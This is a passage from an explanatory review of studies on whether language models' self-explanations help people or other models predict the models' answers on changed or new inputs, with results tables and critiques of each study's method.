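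- reversing an assumption, so that a question about using Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as bowling pins supposes that someone has modified them to the right size, shape and weight

| Type of changed question | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by language models | 53% | 53% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
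| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could produce a difference of this size, and so could practice, because people always predicted first without the explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply directly to the changed question. People had trouble when the change affected something the explanation did not specify. After reading that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", one participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer once the conditions changed. Other explanations drew attention to details that had little to do with GPT-4's next answer. One compared mail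 carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would describe police work as dangerous.

Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, took the same kind of test on a larger set of questions and scored about 31 and 15 points higher on average with the explanations. These gains are not comparable with the 2 points for people, because people had to guess even when they had no idea, while the language models could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

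In one condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, both with and without access to GPT-4's reasoning.

| | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct when it made one | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct overall | 66.0% | 80.9% |

Overall accuracy is the first row multiplied by the second. It rose by 15 points, mostly because GPT-4.1 made predictions more often. Those predictions were only 2 points more accurate. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined to make one, its accuracy would have risen by 7 points, from about 78 to 85 percent. That is still more than people gained, although language models can use shortcuts that most people can't.

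### Explanations that quote the evidence

Feature weights can also be put into sentences, and in June 2026 Hong and Roth compared explanations of this kind with self-explanations. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The changed question was a different question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini had to predict the model's exact answer. These answers were only a few words long, so the results may not apply to open-ended writing.

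The researchers measured the influence of each part of a passage by altering that part and recording how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model reworded the same evidence more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy over the 1,204 pairs of questions.

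| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

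Quoting the most influential sentence helped more than giving the explanation the model wrote after answering. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points, so the quoted sentence's influence on the model mattered. Fluent wording did not help, since the reworded evidence was among the least useful explanations.

But the comparison is flawed because the instructions for GPT-5 mini, as printed in the study, include both questions and the task model's first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore also gives GPT-5 mini facts it was missing. According to one quoted sentence, for example, in 1804 Arthur Woolf invented a method to reduce heating and cooling, and in 1805 he patented an engine. If the changed question asked when he invented that method, GPT-5 mini could find the answer in the quoted sentence but not in the reworded version, which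 mentions only the patent.

Reasoning written before the answer may have benefited in the same way, because the models were instructed to cite evidence from the passage at each step. In the published example of a successful prediction, the changed question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the reasoning, the passage doesn't mention that office. The predictor correctly expected the model to reply that there was no answer, but this required almost no knowledge of the model.

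This may also be why reasoning did so well here, although it had no clear advantage in the studies by Chen and colleagues or in the January study, and a disadvantage in Mayne and colleagues' appendix. The reasoning here was also far shorter than Qwen 3's, at about 30 to 36 words on average. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor of Llama's answers, reasoning still gave a gain of 18 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence shrank from 17 points to 4.

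### Does a gain mean that the explanation reveals the reasoning?

An explanation may improve predictions partly by giving the predictor useful information about the subject, rather than about the model's reasoning. Suppose a model explains that it expects heart disease because the patient gets chest pain during exercise. A predictor that had overlooked this symptom might now give it more weight in the changed case, as most task models would. This could explain why Mayne and colleagues still got most of the gain when they used other models' explanations. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting Mistral and Qwen by an average of 18.2 points, while those models' own reasoning raised it by 20.3 points.

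Explanations can also help by correcting a predictor's tendency to predict that an answer will change when it stays the same. Mayne and colleagues' predictors often made this mistake without explanations. Qwen3-32B made it in 39 percent of the cases where the task model kept its answer, and in 20 percent with explanations. If the task models kept their answers in two thirds of the pairs, this reduction alone would account for Qwen3-32B's entire gain of 11.9 points.

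The correction might still reflect real information about the model, since an explanation that emphasises age suggests that a change in blood pressure won't matter. But any text that merely made the original answer sound justified could have had the same effect. Explanations must do more than that, because in the January study they generally made the language models less likely to repeat the original answer.

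In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did. This difference is better evidence than the total improvement that self-explanations contain information about the particular model, because both kinds of explanation address the same answer to the same case. The difference is 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which is only about half a point to one point of accuracy. Most of the improvement would therefore have been available to a predictor who saw only another model's explanation.

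A wrong account of a model's reasoning, like the belief that the income classifier looks at jobs instead of degrees, can still provide information about that particular model. Mayne and colleagues' test exposes such mistakes better than most, because the changed case differs in at most two features, so the degree may change while the job stays the same. But the researchers did not choose their pairs to distinguish between rival accounts of a model's rule, and the average gain includes many pairs on which both accounts would predict the same answer. The driving dilemma is an exception, because the principle in GPT-5.2's explanation and a preference for sparing women imply different choices once the men and women swap places.

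## Can a language model stand in for the human predictor?

Language models made most of the predictions in recent studies of explanations, mainly because experiments on people are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 versions of a prediction experiment with GPT-4o mini for about $7. Each version required 20 predictions, or nearly half a million in total, while Hase and Bansal's study collected 2,166 from people. A language model can also predict the same case with and without an explanation, and its first attempt won't influence its second.

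A language model used in place of a human predictor may know more about the subject than a person does, or use an explanation differently, so its score may be a poor measure of what a person would learn.

### Explanations that give away the output

Hase and colleagues used a language model as the predictor in 2020, partly to measure how often explanations leak, or give away, the output. In one of their items, the task model had to choose whether runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. Its explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can name the model's answer from this explanation, but can't tell why the model chose exhaustion over passing out.

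To measure leakage, the predictor has to attempt each item three times: with only the input, with only the explanation, and with both. Hase and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, to do this. The attempt with only the explanation shows which items leak, and the adjusted gain is then:

adjusted gain = (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items) / 2

Suppose that the explanations for 80 out of 100 items leak:

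| Items | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All 100 | 68 (68%) | 90 (90%) | +22 points |

The ordinary gain is 22 points, but the adjusted gain is only (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. The 20 non-leaking explanations made the predictions worse, and the adjustment gives them as much weight as the other 80.

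The adjustment can reverse the assessment of whether explanations help. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, T5 correctly predicted 93.7 percent of one model's outputs when it had the explanations. But the adjusted gain was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead T5.

However, the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of leakage. If every explanation stated the output, all the items would be in the leaking group, and the gain there could still be large. In the item about runners, T5 was wrong without the explanation and right with it, so the item counted as a full success. The adjusted gain can also depend heavily on a few items. Nearly all the explanations that people wrote for the sentence task leaked, so the few that didn't determined half of the score.

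Most later studies prevent leakage through test design, either by using counterfactual tests or, like ConSim, by showing explanations only for practice items.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor that can't tell the task model's output from an explanation may still predict it well by solving the problem itself. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated and extended the ConSim experiments and found signs that language models do this.

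Their task models classified texts by topic, sentiment, emotion or, for short biographies, the person's occupation. The predictors were four open language models with at most 15 billion parameters. In most versions of the test, they received 20 practice texts with the task model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the task model was wrong on half of them.

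The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: LIME's word weights for the practice texts, a small language model's short justification of each output, and concepts, which are patterns in the task model's internal activity. They described each concept by the words that activate it most strongly, such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" for a concept that counts towards "dentist".

In the baseline test mentioned earlier, predictors that had seen only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if they matched all of the task model's correct outputs, they must also have matched at least 40 percent of its errors. If they matched only 90 percent of the correct outputs, they must have matched at least half of the errors.

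A psychologist's biography that is mostly about her university post, for example, might lead both the task model and the predictor to answer "professor".

Explanations added little to the baseline scores. For three of the four predictors, concepts generally raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Word weights produced a statistically significant gain for only one predictor, and the written justifications for none. The fourth predictor, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. Predictors gave the same answer under any two versions of the prompt 77 to 90 percent of the time.

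The content of the concepts also seemed to matter very little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method produced the concept with "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's main concept for dentists consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis, that the predictions come mainly from what the predictor already knows about the task and that explanations change them only slightly. The clearest case is film reviews, where every predictor gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time without practice examples. Yet their predictions matched the task model's labels on only 45 to 53 percent of the reviews, about chance, whatever the prompt contained. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart,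 such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors could not easily solve the task.

The obvious remedy is to tell the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagrees. This generally lowered the scores.

The results fit the shortcut hypothesis but don't prove it, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge. The explanations may have contained too little information about the task model's errors, and the researchers did not test an explanation known to contain enough. The written justifications, for instance, came from a separate language model with no access to the task model's inner workings. The predictors also answered without reasoning first, and they had probably seen similar tasks in training. Larger models that reason might make better use of explanations, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

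Language models gained more from explanations in Mayne and colleagues' counterfactual tests (4 to 11 points) than in Poché and colleagues' tests. In the counterfactual tests, the predictor could read an explanation of a very similar case while it made its prediction. In Poché and colleagues' tests, it had to apply explanations of the practice texts to unrelated ones. Hase and Bansal's human participants also seemed to gain more in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, so the small gains Poché and colleagues found may be partly due to the type of test.

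### Hiding the class names

ConSim tried to block the shortcut by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The predictor then has to use the examples and explanations to work out what each label means before it can apply its knowledge of the task.

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names from the predictor creates a new kind of leakage. They invented an explanation that only names the class, such as giving "surgeon" as the concept for Class_0. It contains no information about how the task model decides who is a surgeon. With the class names hidden, this explanation scored about 2 points higher than the best real method and 14 points higher than no explanation. When the predictor could see the class names, it made a difference of only 0.2 points.

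The invented explanation helped because it revealed what the labels meant, and the predictor could then solve the task itself. Real concepts can do the same, since a reader who sees "teeth" next to Class_0 will guess that the class is "dentist". In a test with hidden class names, one method may beat another only because its words identify the classes more clearly. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, because synonyms and related words would still identify the classes.

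Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including their invented explanation as a baseline whenever the class names are hidden. They also recommend using several predictors and choosing tasks that language models can't easily solve from what they already know.

### How often do language models and people agree?

Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could replace people before they used it as a predictor. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

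kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 75 percent of items and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.5. The table shows results for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and for the task of choosing which of two replies people had preferred.

| Who is being compared | StrategyQA | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
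| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other when judging what answer, if any, an explanation logically implies for a new question. This is good evidence that it can replace them in this task. Chen and colleagues defined the task narrowly because people had disagreed about looser versions. But a person trying to predict a model often has to guess when the explanation implies no answer, and GPT-4 may guess differently.

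*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found much less agreement when people had to make a prediction every time. A language model matched their yes-or-no predictions on 60.1 percent of the questions without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. Random guessing would match about half. The language model may have declined to predict in some of the mismatches, but giving it the same explanations did not bring its predictions closer to people's.

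Hase and colleagues compared T5 with people item by item. Three of the researchers acted as the predictor on 600 items, giving 1,800 responses, three per item. The correlation between T5's gains from the explanations and theirs was 0.29. The explanation corrected T5's wrong prediction on 159 items, but it did the same for people on only 50 of these. On most of the others it made no difference to people, often because they could already predict the output from the input. Explanations that misled T5 usually didn't mislead people, who did worse with the explanation on 23 of those 85 items.

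Even the measure of leakage depended on the predictor. T5 could not predict the output from the explanation alone on 214 items, but the human predictors could on 87 of them. T5 was therefore a poor guide to which individual explanations would help a person.

### Forecasting which explanations will help people

An experimenter may only need to know which of several explanations would help people most, and a model can sometimes forecast this without predicting as people do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues made such forecasts with a method called SimEvals, which trains a separate small model, or agent, for each kind of explanation. The agent receives what a participant would see and learns from examples to answer the question the participant would be asked. If it does well on new examples, the explanation contains useful information.

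Unlike a language model, an agent knows nothing about the subject before this training. It could still learn to answer from the inputs alone, so the researchers also trained agents without explanations.

They compared agents with people on two new tasks. In the first, people had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. In the second, they had to detect whether some of the ages in the model's training data had been overwritten with the average age. For each task, 20 people saw each kind of explanation, practised on 15 examples and took a test on 15 more.

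The explanations included LIME and SHAP, two methods of calculating feature weights, and a GAM, a type of model that shows the effect of each feature separately.

| Explanation | Rising output: agents | Rising output: people | Altered ages: agents | Altered ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
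| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly predicted that LIME would help people most on the first task, and that SHAP and the GAM would help most on the second. These predictions are useful because the best method for one task helped little on the other. But smaller differences in the agents' performance did not reliably predict differences in people's. On the first task, for example, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

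The agents' scores also overestimated how well people would do. LIME's weights contained almost everything needed for the first task. An agent reached 92.9 percent after four training examples, while people averaged 69.4 percent after 15. Chen, Johnson and colleagues believe that many people, but not all, worked out how to use the weights.

A third comparison, with Hase and Bansal's results, is less convincing. LIME was the best method for both agents and people, and the agents' accuracy with it was between 94 and 100 percent. But the agents saw LIME's weights for the inputs whose outputs they had to predict, and they could probably infer the outputs from those weights. The people in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not see explanations for the test inputs.

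### What a model's score says about people

If an explanation makes a language model's predictions more accurate, and the improvement isn't due to leakage, the explanation contains information that helps with the task. But a person may not notice that information or know how to use it. For example, a computer program could use Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' eight-feature formula to predict every price estimate exactly, but the formula made people's predictions worse.

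The size of a language model's gain is not a good estimate of a person's gain either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the weaker language model gained about twice as much from explanations as the stronger one, largely because it was less accurate without them. On questions with added facts, the weaker model's accuracy started at 40.5 percent and the stronger model's at 62.7 percent. People started at 76 percent on a smaller set of these questions, so they had less room to improve than either model.

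Explanations that don't improve a language model's predictions might still help people. The model may have ignored them because it could solve the task by itself. For example, some heat maps helped people predict the outputs of Colin and colleagues' leaf classifier, but a language model that recognised the plants might have relied on its own answers and predicted no better with the heat maps.

ConSim and the paper by Chen, Johnson and colleagues both present their methods as ways to decide which human studies are worth running, not as replacements for those studies. Testing dozens of explanations on a model and only the best few on people would save a lot of money, but it could discard an explanation that would have helped people.

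## How far do explanations carry over to new inputs, new kinds of reasoning and other models?

People have usually seen a model's output before they read an explanation of it, so they need the explanation mainly for other cases. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) counts an explanation as successful if the reader's resulting understanding of the model also fits its behaviour in other cases.

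Suppose a model explains how it worked out that a train leaving at 9:40 and taking 95 minutes arrives at 11:15. The table lists other cases a reader might then want to predict, and who has predicted each type.

| Distance from the explained case | Example | Who predicted | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed input | The train leaves at 9:50 | Mostly language models | The model's answer |
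| New question on the same topic | When must someone leave to arrive by noon? | GPT-4 and ten people | The chance that the model says "yes" |
| Different topic or task | How much change is due from $20? | People who saw an answer but no explanation | Whether the model would be right |
| Different kind of reasoning | Do the railway's rules allow a refund? | Apparently nobody | – |
| Another model | What does a second model say about the 9:40 train? | GPT-5 mini | The second model's answer |

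In the last row, the problem stays the same and the model changes, so it isn't simply further away than the others.

Explanations may help less as new cases become less like the explained one. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people use an explanation to predict an AI system by judging how similar cases are, much as they do when they predict other people. This works only if the model also treats similar-looking cases alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models with "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, where a small change in phrasing can turn success into failure. A new case can therefore look similar to the explained one even though the model behaves very differently on it.

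### Small changes

Explanations have worked best when the new case was almost the same as the explained one. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, and each model's self-explanations improved predictions about new cases, most of which differed from the explained case in one or two features.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. Five language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, read a transcript of a Qwen model's behaviour and judged yes-or-no claims about what it would do if the input changed. Seeing the Qwen model's explanation did not make them more accurate, whatever their size, and training models to explain themselves did not consistently help. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because it used a different mix of tasks. Most of Mayne and colleagues' cases were short records with a fixed list of features, so an explanation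 that named the important ones covered much of what could change, while a transcript can change in many more ways.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* allows a rough comparison between questions closer to the original and questions further from it. Explanations slightly improved people's predictions on the edited questions but not on those that language models had written freely, which could vary more from the original. The study was small, so the difference in results may be due to chance.

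People can also follow an explanation too closely. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, people predicted the next move of a game-playing AI. Those who used the explanations more understood better how the AI worked. However, the group with the improved explanations was also about 9 percent more likely to predict one particular move, apparently because one explanation listed the AI's top five moves. Relying on the explanations this way sometimes made their predictions worse.

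How people use an explanation may affect how well they do without it. *CoAX* (2026) trained some people with feature weights, then tested them without explanations. Those whose answers fitted a strategy of adding up the weights did better than those whose answers fitted what the study calls sensitive-features categorisation.

### New details in a familiar scenario

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed *ALMANACS* so that the cases to be predicted differ from the explained ones. They had GPT-4 write scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. In one scenario, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the model has to say whether it would save the single patient. The group might be orphans who need emergency surgery or convicted criminals who need organ transplants, and the single patient might be a famous pianist. Each scenario has 15⁵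 versions, or about 759,000.

The explained examples used only some of the phrases. The test questions combined those phrases in new ways and also included phrases absent from the examples. A predictor might read explanations of cases about orphans and criminals, then have to predict the model's answer about a group of journalists.

The benchmark has 15 scenarios for each of 12 topics, such as hiring, moral dilemmas and power seeking. Mills and colleagues kept the scenarios where generalising from the examples to the test questions was hardest. They also avoided questions with a correct answer, so that a predictor could not score well by solving the problem.

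The task models were Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion), which are far weaker than today's leading models. GPT-4 estimated the probability that the task model would answer "yes" to a new question. It was given the ten most similar examples from the same scenario, each with the task model's probability of answering "yes". It was never given an explanation of the new question, so no explanation could give away the answer.

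Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation. One was a similar question to which the task model gave a clearly different answer, and another was the task model's own step-by-step account of its answer. The other two listed the question's most important words, with importance measured by the model's attention in one and by integrated gradients, a method that calculates how much each word contributed to the output, in the other. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. If the task model has a 70 percent chance of saying "yes" and the predictor estimates 55 percent, the gap is 15 percentage points.

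| Basis of the prediction | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the task model's average | 21 | 22 |
| Ten examples without explanations | 15 | 12 |
| Examples with contrasting questions | 14 | 12 |
| Examples with the model's own accounts | 14 | 12 |
| Examples with words ranked by attention | 14 | 13 |
| Examples with words ranked by integrated gradients | 14 | 13 |

GPT-4 learned a lot from the examples but almost nothing from the explanations. The largest improvement from explanations on any topic was 4 points, when GPT-4 was given attention lists for Flan-Alpaca's answers about whether someone had behaved badly. The same kind of list improved predictions of Vicuna's answers on that topic by only 1 point.

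GPT-4 might simply have been unable to apply an explanation to new phrases. To check this, Mills and colleagues replaced the task model with a formula that gave each phrase a score, multiplied it by a weight for its blank, and added up the results. They then wrote explanations of the formula themselves. They reported these results as a divergence, which penalises large mistakes much more than small ones. If *y* is the true probability of "yes" and *z* the prediction, then:

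divergence = *y* × ln(*y* / *z*) + (1 − *y*) × ln((1 − *y*) / (1 − *z*))

A perfect prediction gives a divergence of 0. When *y* is 0.7, a prediction of 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.05 and a prediction of 0.1 gives 1.03.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average divergence was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always guessing the average. A vague explanation, which described how much each blank mattered and which phrases had the highest and lowest scores, reduced it to 0.30. An explanation that gave the weights and the scores of the phrases in the examples reduced it to 0.16. Neither explanation included scores for the new phrases, but GPT-4 could probably estimate them because the formula gave similar scores to phrases with similar meanings.

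An explanation can therefore carry over to new details when the model follows a simple rule and the explanation states it. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna may not have followed rules this simple, or the explanations may not have revealed them. The explanations might have been just as unhelpful with familiar phrases, so the new phrases may not have been the obstacle.

Ten people, who each worked for 40 hours, made the same kind of predictions about Flan-Alpaca on five of the topics. Overall, no kind of explanation made a clear difference for them either, but some explanations helped them on the hiring questions, where GPT-4 did equally well without them. People were less accurate than GPT-4 on almost every topic.

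### New documents and new patients

An explanation of how a model summarised one news article might also apply to an article on an unrelated subject. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations carry over in this way for news summaries and for replies to patients' medical questions.

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers divided each explanation into points and checked how many reappeared in a new output. Suppose a model explains that its summary covers the key event, when it happened and any relevant quotes. If a new article contains all of these, the new summary should too. If the summary includes the event and the date but no quote, the explanation's precision is 2/3. The researchers excluded new inputs if any part of the explanation did not apply to them.

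Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in this way. Generality again measures how varied the new inputs were.

| Task | When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical replies | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical replies | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

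In one medical example, the model's explanation for a patient with a blocked nose mentioned an endoscopy or scan, a test for bacteria and rinsing the nose with salt water. When another patient described the same symptoms, the model recommended an allergy medicine and a salt-water spray, so only one of the three points reappeared.

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations may work better for tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than for tasks that depend on knowledge, such as giving medical advice. Poché and colleagues describe this result as showing that explanations help more with skill-based tasks. But no one in Limpijankit and colleagues' study made predictions without the explanations, so we can't tell how much they helped. For example, a reader would expect almost any news summary to mention the key event, even without an explanation.

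The comparison between skill and knowledge is also uncertain because it covers only two tasks, and the researchers asked for a different kind of explanation in each. They told the models to describe their approach to summarising in general terms, but to name specific symptoms, causes and recommendations in the medical task. GPT-4 Turbo also made mistakes in dividing up 43 percent of the medical explanations, compared with 4 percent of the news ones. In a larger test with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, precision was mostly higher for news, but it was 0.66 on both tasks for the explanations Llama 3 wrote after its output.

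Medical replies may be harder to predict because a small addition to the question can change the whole reply. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise. A model might suggest warming up properly and exercising less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. An explanation of the first reply would be little help in predicting the second.

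### From one task to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use one of a language model's answers to judge what else it can do. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants saw no explanations, and they predicted whether the model would be right rather than what it would answer.

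For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs more likely to prompt a change, and trained BERT to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a correct one.

When people did generalise, their predictions could be badly wrong. After seeing Llama 2 70B correctly answer a question about the share of income people spend, they became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The model also correctly tracked which positions Alice, Bob and Claire played in a football match after a series of swaps. People reasonably became more confident about an almost identical puzzle, but the model got that wrong too.

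Mistakes like these can make a better model less useful. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can also answer questions about multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A person who uses the first model only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If that person assumes the second model can do all three and asks it equal numbers of each type of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

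To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. Let *b* be the estimated belief that the model will answer the next question correctly. The score for each question, before averaging and rescaling, is:

*b* if the model is right, or α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The weight α is larger for people who want to avoid errors. Someone who uses the model only when they are at least 99 percent sure has an α of 99. Of eight models, GPT-4 scored highest with equal weights (0.569) but lowest with α at 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident.

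The evidence for this is weak. When α is 99, the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* on the questions the model gets wrong, so people would have given GPT-4 slightly more than a 60 percent chance of answering correctly on questions it got wrong. They would have given about the same chance to Alpaca, a much smaller model, which had the highest score at 0.392. The two models' chances differ by about one percentage point, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

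Other research suggests that people misjudge how far they can generalise. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that beliefs about an AI system on one task affected beliefs about it on others, and suggests that users form one overall picture of the system. Vafa and colleagues' participants generalised less readily, perhaps because they had seen only one answer. An explanation might correct such mistakes by telling people where a model's ability ends. Vafa and colleagues suggest studying how explanations affect how people generalise.

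### A different kind of reasoning

No published study seems to have had people read explanations of one reasoning pattern and then predict a model that is using another. For example, people might learn from explanations that a model answers questions about birds by applying a general rule, such as "all birds can fly". They would then predict how it decides whether a monkey would outlive a human, which requires it to compare two numbers.

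Explanations may not carry over to new kinds of reasoning. The pupil who wrote down the wrong digit when he carried made the same mistake in addition and multiplication, but both procedures include carrying. Applying a rule about birds and comparing lifespans may share no steps, although a reader might still learn something general from an explanation of one, such as that the model tends to ignore exceptions.

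*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) comes fairly close to teaching people a model's reasoning. The researchers looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They kept concepts they could teach to another AI and that were new compared with human games. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated these concepts, and all four performed better after studying the puzzles.

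The grandmasters applied the concepts they had studied, so this shows that people can use a model's idea in new positions, but not that learning one idea helps them with another. They also learned from examples instead of written explanations. Four of the best players in the world may learn much more from a chess puzzle than most people would.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

One model's explanation can help predict another model's answers. Hong and Roth found that when GPT-5 mini predicted the answers of Mistral and Qwen, Llama's reasoning helped it almost as much as those models' own reasoning did.

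Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, asked instead whether a reasoning text from one model would lead other models to the same answer. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the text that one model had written about a problem, had another language model delete any sentence that stated the answer, and inserted the rest where a second reasoning model would normally write its own reasoning. The second model then answered the same problem.

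The tests used two kinds of problem. In medical calculation, a model read a patient note and worked out a clinical value. In instruction induction, it saw five input-output pairs and had to write the instruction that connected them, such as "find the shortest item and count its letters".

On the medical calculations, two models gave the same answer 25 percent of the time at baseline and up to 66 percent of the time when they were given the same reasoning text. On instruction induction, agreement rose from 54 to 62 percent. The instruction induction measure gives partial credit for instructions with similar meanings, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

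The 62 percent came from texts that several models wrote together. At each step, some models generated short continuations, and another model selected the one to which it gave the highest probability. Pal and colleagues hoped this would remove patterns specific to one model.

Models given the same text often agreed on a wrong answer. The table shows how often models got the medical calculations right after sentences stating the answer were removed from the texts.

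| Source of the reasoning text | Nemotron 1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 10% | 45% | 29% |
| The model itself | 14% | 43% | 32% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 24% | 23% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21% | 26% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 43% | 39% |
| QwQ 32B | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| DAPO 32B | 31% | 39% | 38% |
| Best combination of models | 39% | 41% | 40% |

Text from the weakest model reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 45 to 24 percent, while text from the strongest models more than doubled the weakest model's accuracy. Average accuracy never exceeded 40 percent, so two models can't both have been right on more than 40 percent of the problems. When they agreed on 66 percent, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 26 percent.

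Agreement can also rise without accuracy improving. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems. Agreement among other models given its texts then rose from 11 to 39 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated some of the texts for clarity, ease of following and how confident they felt that they understood them. The texts that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings. However, the comparison covered only four ways of producing the texts, and participants did not have to use a text to predict or solve anything. Pal and colleagues explain that many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations. Hase and Bansal found that higher ratings did not go with better predictions, which is a reason not to treat these ratings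 as evidence of understanding.

### Steering a model and teaching a person

A reasoning text can lead one model to an answer without giving it any information about the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model is asked for the body mass index of someone who weighs 80 kilograms and is 2 metres tall. It writes that 80 must be divided by 2 squared, and the researchers delete the sentence that gives the result. A second model continues from there and answers 20. The two models agree because the second one finished the first one's calculation.

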